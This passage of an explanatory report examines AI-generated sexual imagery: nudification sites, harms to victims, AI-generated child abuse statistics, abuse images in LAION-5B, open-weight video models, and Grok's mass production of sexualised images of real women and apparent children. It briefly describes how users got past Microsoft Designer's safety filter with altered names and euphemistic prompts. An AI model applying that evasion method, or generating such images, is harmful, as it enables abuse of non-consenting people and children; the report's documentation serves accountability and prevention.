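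*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 popular nudification sites in July 2024. The researchers uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give anyone's picture to such a site, so their findings cover what the sites advertised and the rules they stated.

Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women. Nine offered to show the person in a sexual act. Half mentioned that the user needed the person's consent, but only seven did so outside the terms of service. Six never asked users to confirm they were adults. Only seven required the person in the photograph to be an adult, and all seven put this requirement in the terms of service, where few users would see it.

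The services operate much like other online businesses. Five of the 20 sold their best-paying customers an API, which lets a customer build another nudification site on the same system. An article published by USENIX, a computing association, describes affiliate programmes that pay commissions of up to 50% for bringing in new users. Cui and colleagues report that the cheapest services charge six cents an image.

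The trade was still active in October 2025, when one well-known service had at least 1.98 million visits to its main address, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Ding and colleagues argue that closing a single site does little because the abuse depends on 11 kinds of technology, from training data and models to search engines, app stores and payment processors.

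### Victims and schools

Surveys of teenagers suggest that many know of a case. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. They also cite a finding by the British charity Internet Matters (2024) that 13% of UK teenagers had had some experience with a nude deepfake. Neither figure measures how many teenagers have been victims, because a whole school can hear about a single fake and the British figure includes teenagers who had only come across one. Teenagers may also have understood the question differently, since 61% of the children in the charity's survey did not know or understand the word "deepfake".

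Schools have reported pupils using nudification apps on classmates, mostly girls, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts. A Beverly Hills middle school expelled five students after one such incident, according to an NBC News report cited in *It Takes a Forum* (2026).

The newest British figures come from Report Remove, a helpline where under-18s can report nude images of themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, runs it with the counselling service Childline. In the first half of 2026, 420 reports included imagery that the child believed was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts judged that 268 of the 2026 reports contained illegal material,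 up from 221 in all of 2025.

Fakes already appeared in 21% of all reports in 2025, according to IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove*. The helpline only began asking about them that year, so some of the later increase may reflect greater awareness. The figures also omit children who never found out about an image or never told anyone.

Nearly every study of the images finds that women are the main targets. But in a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, described in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), men reported more victimisation than women did. Counts of public images and models miss fakes that people send privately, while survey results depend on what respondents know and how they understand the question. The 2019 survey also predates the tools that made private individuals easy to target.

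Victims and researchers describe the abuse as a way to humiliate people as well as a source of sexual gratification. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher who was herself a target, wrote that its deeper purpose was to "humiliate, shame, and objectify women", particularly those who speak out. *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and online harm, examined requests for fakes and discussions about them. It concluded that control and power were more basic motives than arousal, and that some people posted the images publicly to do as much damage as possible.

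Fakes can do harm even when they are unconvincing. The technology news site 404 Media reported on a woman who learned about fakes of herself in January 2026, when users were making large numbers of sexualised images with the chatbot Grok. A friend wrote to warn her that pictures were going around, and said that she was sorry and that they did not look real. The woman still had to deal with other people having seen them.

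Rani Govender of the child protection charity NSPCC says children who contact Childline about fakes are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. Mink and colleagues cite research that documents post-traumatic stress and suicide among victims of intimate image abuse. Ding and colleagues add that some victims withdraw from online life. That can affect politics too. In 2024, campaigners found tens of thousands of sexual fakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

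Removing the images is difficult. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises research that found victims often faced "opaque, hostile, and ineffective" reporting processes on online platforms.

### How much depends on open weights?

Cui and colleagues provide the most direct estimate. They ran the 4chan images through a commercial detector that detects traces left by particular generators and ranks the most likely sources. They attributed each image to the top-ranked generator. For videos, they tested five frames and took the majority result.

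The detector attributed 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux, or about 58% together. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo, both open-weight video generators. About two-thirds of the model files that users shared on the board were for SDXL or Flux, which fits this pattern.

These percentages are uncertain. The researchers always used the detector's most likely match, even when its confidence was low, and did not report how accurately it identifies models that users have altered. They also excluded photographs in which AI had replaced only the clothing, which are mostly what nudification services sell, because the detector often misclassified them as real. SDXL accounted for 36% of the celebrity images but only 18% of those of private people, who had previously been harder to target.

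Nobody outside the services has shown what share of them use open models. Gibson and colleagues studied what the sites offered, not which models they ran. Kamachee and colleagues argue that open models and community tools made dozens of these apps possible. That is likely, because an open model costs nothing to license and its developer cannot cut off a service that misuses it.

Hosted models have also contributed. Ding and colleagues cite reports of people using ChatGPT and Gemini to put women from photographs into bikinis, and Grok produced sexualised images on a far larger scale. The contrast between open and hosted models was sharper in the first years after 2022. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale, although researchers got some sexual content past its safeguards.

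Some of the abuse would have happened without any of these models. A Reddit community for face-swapped pornography had about 90,000 subscribers before the site banned it in early 2018. A 2019 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. On the five most popular sites for them, all the targets were women and 99% were entertainers. Face-swapping took much skill and worked best with a lot of footage of the target, so the older tools would probably have continued to produce fakes of celebrities.

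They were much less suited to targeting a classmate or colleague. ActiveFence, a company that sells content-moderation services, estimated that the number of sexual deepfake images rose by 87% from 2022 to 2023, while the number of discussion threads about making such images of private people rose by 400%. The comparison is only suggestive, because images and threads are different units and the company has a commercial interest in the problem. But it fits the technical history, in which the new tools made the biggest difference for targets with few photographs online.

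Undressing apps already existed in 2019 and would have improved without Stable Diffusion, though probably more slowly. One of them could not produce images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women. To match open diffusion models, the apps' developers would have had to train a strong general image model themselves or wait for another company to publish one.

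## 2023 to 2026: AI-generated images of child sexual abuse

The tools that made it easy to fake sexual images of adults could also produce such images of children. In 2023, researchers and child-protection bodies began documenting AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on offenders' forums. Late that year, a researcher also found links to abuse images of real children in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. Counts of AI-generated material have risen sharply since. Some of that growth reflects how companies search for and report the material, and one widely quoted American figure consisted mostly of false alarms.

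### The first reports

In June 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, published *Generative ML and CSAM* with two co-authors from Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection software. They estimated that realistic AI images made up less than 1% of the abuse files shared in the offender communities they examined. The share had been rising since August 2022, the month Stability AI released Stable Diffusion.

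The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published its first report on the subject in October 2023. Its analysts had counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to a single dark-web forum in one month. They assessed the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 of them illegal under British law.

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025), a review of the harms, gives the illegal share as 27%, but that counts only the images the analysts assessed. The share of everything posted is about 15%, and the true figure could be higher because nobody assessed the rest.

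The IWF also reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Critics had pointed to this weakness of an open-weight release in 2022.

### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel reported that LAION-5B, the source of Stable Diffusion's training data, included links to sexual abuse images of real children that LAION's filtering had missed.

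Thiel had to search without looking at the pictures. He focused on entries that LAION's classifier had rated most likely to be unsafe, and checked them with Microsoft's PhotoDNA. This tool computes a hash, a short numerical fingerprint that stays nearly the same when an image is resized or recompressed, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. To find uncatalogued abuse images, Thiel also used a classifier and searched for pictures similar to the confirmed ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such material, checked the results where possible.

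He identified 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside experts confirmed 1,008. The real number was probably higher, because many links had stopped working by 2023, the search covered only part of the collection in depth, and hash matching finds only images already catalogued.

LAION withdrew its datasets that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF, the Canadian centre and other partners. The withdrawal could not affect copies already downloaded or models already trained. Ó Ciardha and colleagues note that the training data for Stable Diffusion's early versions contained some illegal images.

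It is less clear how much these few thousand images contributed to what the models could do. In *Position*, a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on harmless photographs of blond people and, separately, of people wearing glasses. Given enough examples of each, the models could draw blond people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed the two together. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual content may combine them in the same way.

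Thiel made a similar point about Stable Diffusion, though he thought the abuse images probably had some influence too. Removing them was necessary for the sake of the children pictured, whose images developers had been unknowingly copying and processing, but removal alone could not make a model safe.

### What the IWF has counted

The IWF's analysts assess images and videos one by one, so its figures are the closest available to a count of actual material. In the first half of 2026, the analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal, 40% more than the 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24, 2026).

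The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 before rising again in 2026, so the comparison with 2025 makes the rise look steadier than it was. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them stills. The first half of 2026 had slightly fewer stills than all of 2024. At the same pace, 2026 would end about 80% above 2024.

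The number of videos the IWF found also rose, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. It had found 1,286 by the end of June 2025 (IWF, 2025), so it found the other 2,157 in the second half of the year. Analysts placed 65% of the year's videos in the most severe category under British law.

The IWF's analysts believe that some offenders moved from stills to video when developers released several open-weight video models in 2025, though the charity does not track this shift systematically. Such a shift would explain why the number of stills fell while the number of videos rose.

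The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. The 8,029 files in the 2025 total came from only 491 reports, an average of 16 each, so a few large finds can change a year's result. The IWF says in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that AI-generated material is still a comparatively small part of all the abuse imagery it deals with.

### The American figures

The American numbers are much larger and harder to interpret. US companies must report any suspected CSAM they become aware of to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system run by the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025.

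Childlight, a research institute on child safety, used the first and last of these figures to calculate a rise of more than 8,400% in two years. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* covered the calculation in November 2026 and pointed out that a report is not the same as a victim or an image. NCMEC divides the 2025 reports as follows:

| What the report concerned | Number in 2025 |
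|---|---|
| A user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| A user trying to generate it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | 30,000+ |
| A user engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, with no written prompt in the report | 145,000+ |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 200,000+ |

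Fewer than 2% of the reports fall in the first row. The first three rows together contain about 182,000 reports of people possessing, making or trying to make such images. This is the most useful single figure for misuse, but it includes failed attempts, and uploads of existing abuse images from which an AI system may have produced nothing. In half of all the reports, NCMEC could not determine what part AI had played.

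Duplicate images are another problem. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 for any reason were unique, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC does not give a separate figure for AI-related reports.

NCMEC's first total for the year, published in March in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), was 1.5 million AI-related reports. NCMEC explained there that 1.1 million of these came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing investigators could act on. The 400,000 figure excludes them.

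Amazon had been scanning public web data before training its models on it, and reported every apparent match. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports and withdrew the other 99.6% as false positives. The company had set its scanner to flag doubtful matches to avoid missing any abuse images. These images are so rare among billions of web files that even a scanner that wrongly flags only one file in several thousand will produce mostly false alarms.

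By then, the false alarms had already misled the public. In July 2025, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, and described a flood of AI-generated images. Pfefferkorn pointed out in her January 2026 *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and that none of those concerned AI-generated material. She blamed both Amazon and the reporting form, on which companies ticked the same "Generative AI" box for anything from a newly made image to a text request or an old photograph in training data.

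A press release for a Senate bill had repeated the newspaper's interpretation. In July 2026, Kale and colleagues still cited NCMEC's total for early 2025 as a count of reports about AI-generated material.

Pfefferkorn concluded that AI-generated CSAM had never massively increased and that companies reported very little of it. The first conclusion was a fair correction of the 2025 headlines, but NCMEC's later breakdown suggests the second was too optimistic. Even excluding Amazon's reports, the breakdown includes about 182,000 reports of users possessing, making or trying to make such images.

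It is unknown how much of the remaining increase comes from better detection. OpenAI made 947 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2024, according to a letter on Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, and about 75,000 in the first half of 2025, according to *New York Times* figures quoted by Pfefferkorn. OpenAI's products had many more users by 2025, and a company that scans more thoroughly will also report more. According to Radar Digital's *Child exploitation and AI*, Childlight's researchers similarly warned that better detection and changes in reporting may account for part of the 8,400% increase.

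A count of files avoids some of these problems. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that submitted the files had labelled just over 11,000 as AI-generated. Even if all 158,000 had arrived in 2025, they would have made up about 0.25% of that year's 61.8 million files. The true share could be higher, since staff may mistake a convincing fake for a photograph.

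The American figures cannot be used to compare open models with hosted ones. A company can report what happens on its own servers, but images made by someone running Stable Diffusion at home do not appear in the statistics until that person uploads or sends them. The reports therefore overrepresent hosted services, and the most careful companies may appear to have the worst problem. Kale and colleagues write that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models adapted to produce it, derive from open-source models. They give no percentage, but the IWF's observations since 2023 are consistent with their claim.

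### How the images harm children

Some of the images depict real children who have already been abused. Offenders make them from existing photographs of the victim, sometimes years after police rescued the child. IWF analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim from earlier, real material. Survivors suffer trauma when images of their abuse circulate, and Ó Ciardha and colleagues expect this to continue when offenders multiply or alter those images. They also suggest that new fakes could distort survivors' memories, though research has not yet established whether AI images cause a distinct kind of trauma.

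Other victims had never appeared in such material before. NCMEC knows of more than 275 children who were direct victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. This is a minimum, because it counts only children who were identified. In many cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

Offenders also use fakes for extortion, so a child can become a target without having sent anyone a picture. NCMEC has seen cases in which offenders fabricated a nude picture of a child who had refused to send one, then used it to demand real images. Fabricated images featured in 11% of reports of financial sexual extortion for which Thorn and NCMEC could identify the tactics. In a later survey by Thorn, 13% of American victims of sexual extortion said that the offender had used AI. In an Australian survey of young people, 41% of victims described the material as digitally manipulated, which can include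 ordinary photo editing. These figures come from different groups and different questions, so they do not establish a trend.

Fakes also take up investigators' time. The police and child-protection agencies try to identify the children in abuse images because some are still in danger. When a picture might be synthetic, they have to find out whether there is a child to rescue, and an altered photograph may have lost background details that would have shown where it was taken. Companies could help by labelling AI images, but they have good reason to hesitate, because if they wrongly label a real photograph as AI-generated, investigators may give low priority to a child who needs help immediately. The IWF also warns that offenders can claim that genuine evidence against them is fake.

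### The dispute over wholly synthetic images

These harms are clearest when the image depicts a real child. People disagree more about pictures of children who do not exist. In 2018, before diffusion models, the philosophers Ole Martin Moen and Aksel Braanen Sterri considered computer-generated images, fictional depictions and similar material. Ó Ciardha and colleagues summarise them as arguing that the material may not be inherently harmful if no real child is involved, and that it might give some people an outlet that keeps them from abusing a child.

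Few academics defend this position outright for AI images. But Ó Ciardha and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that some people in technology companies treat images of fictional children as a lower priority, either because they consider them less harmful or because they worry about free expression.

The first claim depends on a condition that today's image generators rarely meet. Some models were trained on datasets containing real abuse images, and offenders have adapted others using photographs of particular children. A viewer usually cannot tell whether a face belongs to a real person. Even a picture with no connection to any real child can take up investigators' time if it looks like a photograph, and this objection applies regardless of the images' effect on viewers.

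The second claim is about behaviour, and the evidence on both sides is weak. Some population studies, including one by Diamond and colleagues in 2011, found that sexual offences, including child abuse, were less common when pornography, including CSAM, was easier to obtain. Many other things changed in those societies at the same time, so the studies cannot establish that easier access was the cause.

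By contrast, Insoll and colleagues found in 2022 that people who viewed CSAM more often, or viewed more extreme material, were more likely to seek contact with children. Many respondents feared that their own behaviour would escalate. This is also a correlation, and people already inclined to abuse a child may view more of the material. Neither study tested AI-generated images.

The remaining arguments for escalation rest mainly on theory and on what offenders write. Researchers suggest that users build up tolerance and seek more extreme material, and that online groups reassure them that nobody is hurt. The IWF found forum users discussing AI images as a way to lead newcomers to real abuse material, which is evidence of intent but not of how often the approach works. Ó Ciardha and colleagues acknowledge that little direct evidence links beliefs that minimise harm to the risk of offending.

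They conclude that the risks substantially outweigh any speculative benefit, but they leave room for research on whether some tightly controlled material, never based on real children, could help some people avoid offending. Their conclusion is reasonable for the images that circulate now. It relies more on known harm to identifiable children and to investigations than on proof that synthetic images turn viewers into abusers. A supervised treatment, if one were ever possible, would be very different from a generator that anyone can run in private.

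### What developers can detect

To detect abuse images, developers mainly use hash matching, which compares a file with a list of known images, and classifiers, which estimate whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. OpenAI uses both. It checks for matches with images from Thorn's library and from its own child-safety team, and runs Thorn's classifier on material that users upload. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points other developers to similar tools, including a list of known AI-generated images from NCMEC and a standalone classifier from Google.

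Hash matching works well for old photographs that offenders keep sharing. A newly generated image's hash is not on any list, so a company needs a classifier to detect it. Training a good classifier normally requires examples of the material, which the law rightly bars most developers from possessing.

Kale and colleagues examine this conflict in detail. Safety researchers usually try to make a model misbehave, fix the problems they find, and repeat. Testing for CSAM this way would mean deliberately generating abuse images, which US law forbids. Some developers test with harmless substitutes, as in the experiment with blond hair and glasses, and others don't test at all. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold abuse images and train detection tools on them, but not to generate new ones. Law-enforcement agencies are allowed to do all of this, but they often lack the money or expertise to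 evaluate AI models. A developer may therefore release a model without direct evidence that its safeguards work.

The paper sets out 15 open problems. One is how much training data a developer can leave uncleaned before the model learns the forbidden subject. Earlier experiments with substitutes have only begun to answer this. Another is how to remove a subject from a model after training. Existing methods suppress the subject but don't reliably remove it, and retraining from scratch is expensive.

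The problems are hardest for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor use or stop people from removing the safeguards by fine-tuning. Sites that host models can block known abusive ones by checking each file's fingerprint against a list, but the usual type of fingerprint matches only exact copies. Watermarks could help investigators tell synthetic images from photographs, and Amazon embeds an invisible one in every image its models generate. For downloadable models, researchers still need a watermark that survives fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues regard resistance to harmful fine-tuning as one of the most urgent problems.

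A possible weakness in their argument, which they discuss, is that child safety may need more consistent use of existing methods more than it needs new ones. NCMEC's records offer some support for this. More than 2,000 companies have registered to send it reports, but only 78 had chosen to use its list of 12.1 million hashes by the end of 2025. NCMEC also named 12 companies, including Amazon's AI division and Grok's developer, xAI, whose reports mostly lacked enough information to determine where an offence had happened.

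Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC still criticised the company's reports publicly, and noted significant improvements from both Amazon and xAI in early 2026. Better reporting requires no new research, but it can only cover services that a company runs itself.

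## 2024 to 2026: video generators and misused hosted services

After 2022, it was reasonable to expect that whenever a company previewed a powerful new kind of generator, someone would soon publish a downloadable rival and people would use it to make sexual fakes. It was also reasonable to expect much less abuse of models that stayed on their owners' servers. AI video, which improved sharply from 2024, tests the first expectation, while Microsoft's image generator and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, test the second.

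### Sora and the downloadable video models

OpenAI announced Sora on 15 February 2024, according to Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora*. It could make up to a minute of realistic video from a short description or a still image. As with DALL-E 2, OpenAI began with a restricted preview, open to testers looking for harms and to some artists, designers and filmmakers. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* describes months of work with hundreds of artists from more than 60 countries. On 9 December, OpenAI opened Sora to paying ChatGPT users (Crouse, 2024, *OpenAI’s Sora*). The company limited how users could depict people and had to pause new accounts because of heavy demand, according to ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people*.

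The table compares these dates with those of 2022. It dates each downloadable video model by the month of the paper describing it.

| Step | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted preview | DALL-E 2, 6 April 2022 | Sora, 15 February 2024 |
| OpenAI opens access | 28 September 2022, after 175 days | 9 December 2024, after 298 days, to paying users |
| Downloadable models | Stable Diffusion, 138 days after the preview | Stable Video Diffusion, about 3 months before the preview |
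| | | CogVideoX, about 6 months after |
| | | HunyuanVideo, about 10 months after |
| | | Wan, about 13 months after |

Stability AI published Stable Video Diffusion in November 2023, before OpenAI unveiled Sora, so it cannot have been a response to Sora. The model extended latent diffusion, the compression method behind Stable Diffusion. Andreas Blattmann, who is listed first on its paper, had helped to invent that method. As with images, developers outside OpenAI were already working on the technology before OpenAI showed what it could do.

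Sora was still a large advance. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* described it as significantly ahead of every other video generator in February 2024, and named four hosted rivals that had started to catch up by November. The fairer counterpart to Stable Diffusion is therefore one of the later downloadable models. Depending on the model chosen, the gap was 6 to 13 months, compared with four and a half months in 2022. Video takes more computation than still images, which probably accounts for some of the extra time. There is no good evidence on whether Sora sped up the development of any of these models.

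The 2022 sequence repeated, but more slowly and in a different order. OpenAI kept Sora restricted for 70% longer than DALL-E 2, and the Chinese company Tencent published HunyuanVideo in the same month that OpenAI opened access to Sora. People who disliked Sora's limits could soon run a capable model whose developer could not enforce limits on its use.

### Which video models people used for sexual content

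In late 2025, Kamachee and colleagues tried to measure which downloadable video models people were using for sexual content. They started with the general-purpose video generators on Hugging Face that had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month, and grouped them into ten families. They then checked more than 50 websites, apps and chat groups, most of which did not let them count search results. They chose six Reddit forums (three for sexual AI content and three for other AI art), Civitai, and a site that archives Civitai's models to protect them from moderation.

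Each model has two shares of the search results for all ten models, one for sexual content and one for other content. A model with 20% of the sexual results and 10% of the other results is twice as prominent in sexual content as in other content. The table gives both shares for five of the models.

| Model | Reddit: sexual / other | Variants on Civitai and the archive: sexual / other | Videos on Civitai: sexual / other |
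|---|---|---|---|
| Wan | 40% / 16% | 62% / 41% | 94% / 91% |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% / 24% | 8% / 9% | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% / 9% | 16% / 24% | 5% / 3% |
| LTX-Video | 0.5% / 11% | 6% / 3% | 1% / 6% |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% / 4% | 0.7% / 14% | no data |

Stable Video Diffusion and Wan, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, together accounted for 86% of the results on the sexual forums. Similarly, Cui and colleagues used a detector that attributed two-thirds of the sexual videos on a 4chan board to Wan.

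The evidence of disproportionate use for sexual content is consistent only for Wan, although Kamachee and colleagues make this claim about the first four models in the table. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each exceeded their expected share in only one of three comparisons, and LTX-Video hardly appeared on the sexual forums. Wan accounted for 94% of the sexual videos on Civitai, barely above its 91% share of the other videos, so most of its dominance there comes from its popularity for every kind of video.

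The study also counts sexual content in general, not NCII. The researchers could not lawfully or ethically search for NCII, so they assumed that a model popular for one would be popular for the other. Search results are also a crude measure, and some of the search words, such as "Cosmos" and "mochi", have other meanings. The sites were all in English. The counts leave out tools that animate a still picture from an image generator, which produce a substantial fraction of the AI videos online.

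### What the developers disclosed

Kamachee and colleagues also read the technical reports and licences of all ten models, looking for five kinds of safeguard against sexual misuse.

| Safeguard | Models, out of ten | What the developers disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering sexual material from the training data | 2 | One sentence about Wan, and an email about CogVideoX that gave no details |
| Suppressing sexual content after training, or making it hard to restore | 0 | Nothing |
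| Testing for sexual content | 2 | A passage on tests of Cosmos, which also covered CSAM, and the same email about CogVideoX |
| Staged release | 0 | Nothing |
| Licence terms against NCII | 5 | Between one sentence and two sections |

The researchers asked all ten developers for more information, but only the CogVideoX team answered. No developer reported testing whether users could fine-tune its model to generate sexual content, although variants made this way account for much of the misuse. Stability AI ran a hosted test for about two weeks before it published Stable Diffusion in 2022, but none of the ten developers described a similar test in their reports.

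Developers may take precautions without describing them, and the researchers read only reports in English. The disclosures also do little to explain which models people chose. Alibaba reported filtering Wan's training data, yet Wan became the favourite for sexual video. Mochi 1 accounted for 14% of the ordinary variants and under 1% of the sexual ones, although its developer reported no safeguards. Picture quality and ease of adaptation probably influenced users at least as much as safeguards did. Alibaba's filter may also have been weak, but outsiders cannot judge it from the one sentence describing it.

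### Fake images of Taylor Swift

The first widely known failure of a hosted generator came in late January 2024, when sexualised fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, Musk's social network. One post had more than 45 million views before X took it down. 404 Media traced the images to a Telegram group whose members recommended Designer, a free Microsoft tool.

Microsoft's Designer ran on DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2, and had a safety filter. Members of the group got past the filter by altering celebrities' names slightly and describing a sexual scene without using sexual words. OpenAI had warned of this weakness in 2022. Microsoft said it could not confirm that Designer had produced the Swift images, but it strengthened the filter within days.

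In this case the owner had tried to prevent such images, but a small group found a gap, which the owner could close for every user at once. The images already on X and Telegram kept circulating. Swift's fame also drew the company's attention immediately, an advantage most victims lack.

### Grok

xAI had chosen to allow much more with Grok, which people could use through its own app and website or within X. In 2025 the company gave its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, a "Spicy" mode that could turn generated images into sexualised clips. In late December, X introduced a feature that let users edit any picture posted there with one click. They could also tag Grok in a reply to someone's photograph and ask it to undress the person.

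Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center, a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that the feature produced in those 11 days. An AI classifier marked 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised pictures of realistic-looking people. With the help of AI and a manual check of ages, the researchers found that 101 were likely to show children. They then scaled up:

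estimated total = (number in sample ÷ 20,000) × 4.6 million

The estimate for children is based on only 101 pictures, so from sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The equivalent error for the 3 million estimate is about 1%.

The definition is a greater source of uncertainty than the sampling. The Center counted any realistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit images. Its researchers did not see the users' requests or the original photographs, so they could not tell whether the person was real or had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material. The Center did not claim this, and its definition would include an image of a child in a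 swimsuit.

The researcher Genevieve Oh, cited by Kamachee and colleagues, separately counted 7,751 sexualised images in one hour on 8 January. The Center's average of 190 a minute is about 11,400 an hour, so the two must have counted different things.

Even if only one in a hundred of the 3 million images showed a real person without consent, that would be 30,000 in 11 days, more than the number of sexual images and videos Cui and colleagues found in 41 days on the 4chan board. Grok's users needed no skill, and X gave them an audience. About 117 million people a month were using Grok's AI features by the end of March 2026, according to company filings cited by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

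Earlier data gave little sign of this. When Kamachee and colleagues ran their Reddit searches for Grok Imagine in November 2025, the tool accounted for 12.7% of the sexual results and a larger share of the ordinary ones. Their method measured the preferences of existing communities of makers, while the people who flooded X in January were mostly trying a new button on a site they already used.

### xAI's response and the investigations

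X limited the image feature to paying users on 9 January, 11 days after the surge began. Critics replied that this merely put a price on the abuse. On 14 January, 16 days after the surge began, the company announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing.

The fixes were incomplete. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reported that X had promised to block such images "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal", but that American users could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* covered an investigation that found explicit fakes still on the service. Nearly 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center had identified were still on X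 at least a week later.

Musk said in January that he knew of no "naked underage images" made by Grok, and attributed unexpected results to users who manipulated their prompts. In November, when xAI was part of his rocket company, SpaceX, a spokesperson said that the company had acted promptly and that classifiers now screened every request and every image Grok made. OpenAI had been filtering requests since 2022.

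Regulators moved quickly at first. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that month and gave it five days to confirm the steps it was taking, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*. A group of state attorneys general also asked the company how it would stop Grok from making NCII and CSAM and remove what Grok had already made. The European Commission opened an investigation in late January, and French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to Branch (2026) in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*. The US federal government largely did not intervene.

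Decisions have taken much longer. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in mid-October, without a provisional finding. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December, according to Vergnolle. She found that X had filed three annual risk reports on its service under European law and had not assessed Grok in any of them. In one, X had rated the spread of CSAM on its service as a low risk. Several governments meanwhile passed or tightened laws on nudification tools.

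On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries for misleading consumers about Grok's safety. Oregon's complaint notes that reports of suspected child exploitation from X and xAI to the American CyberTipline rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. These reports include material unrelated to Grok, and some of the rise may reflect more thorough searching. The states join several private claimants. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a suit by three teenagers in Tennessee, one of whom had appeared in sexual fakes made from her yearbook and homecoming photographs.

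### What an owner can change

In November 2024, some of Sora's early testers posted a way for anyone to use it, in protest against what they saw as unpaid publicity work. "It can be shut down anytime, try it now!" one user wrote on X, in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). OpenAI closed access after about three hours, according to Futurism's *Sora Wounds*. It could do so because it hosted the model, whereas Stability AI could do nothing about the copies when someone leaked Stable Diffusion's weights in August 2022.

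The testers had leaked access to a service, not the model's weights. If the weights had leaked, OpenAI would have been in the same position as Stability AI with Stable Diffusion and Alibaba with Wan.

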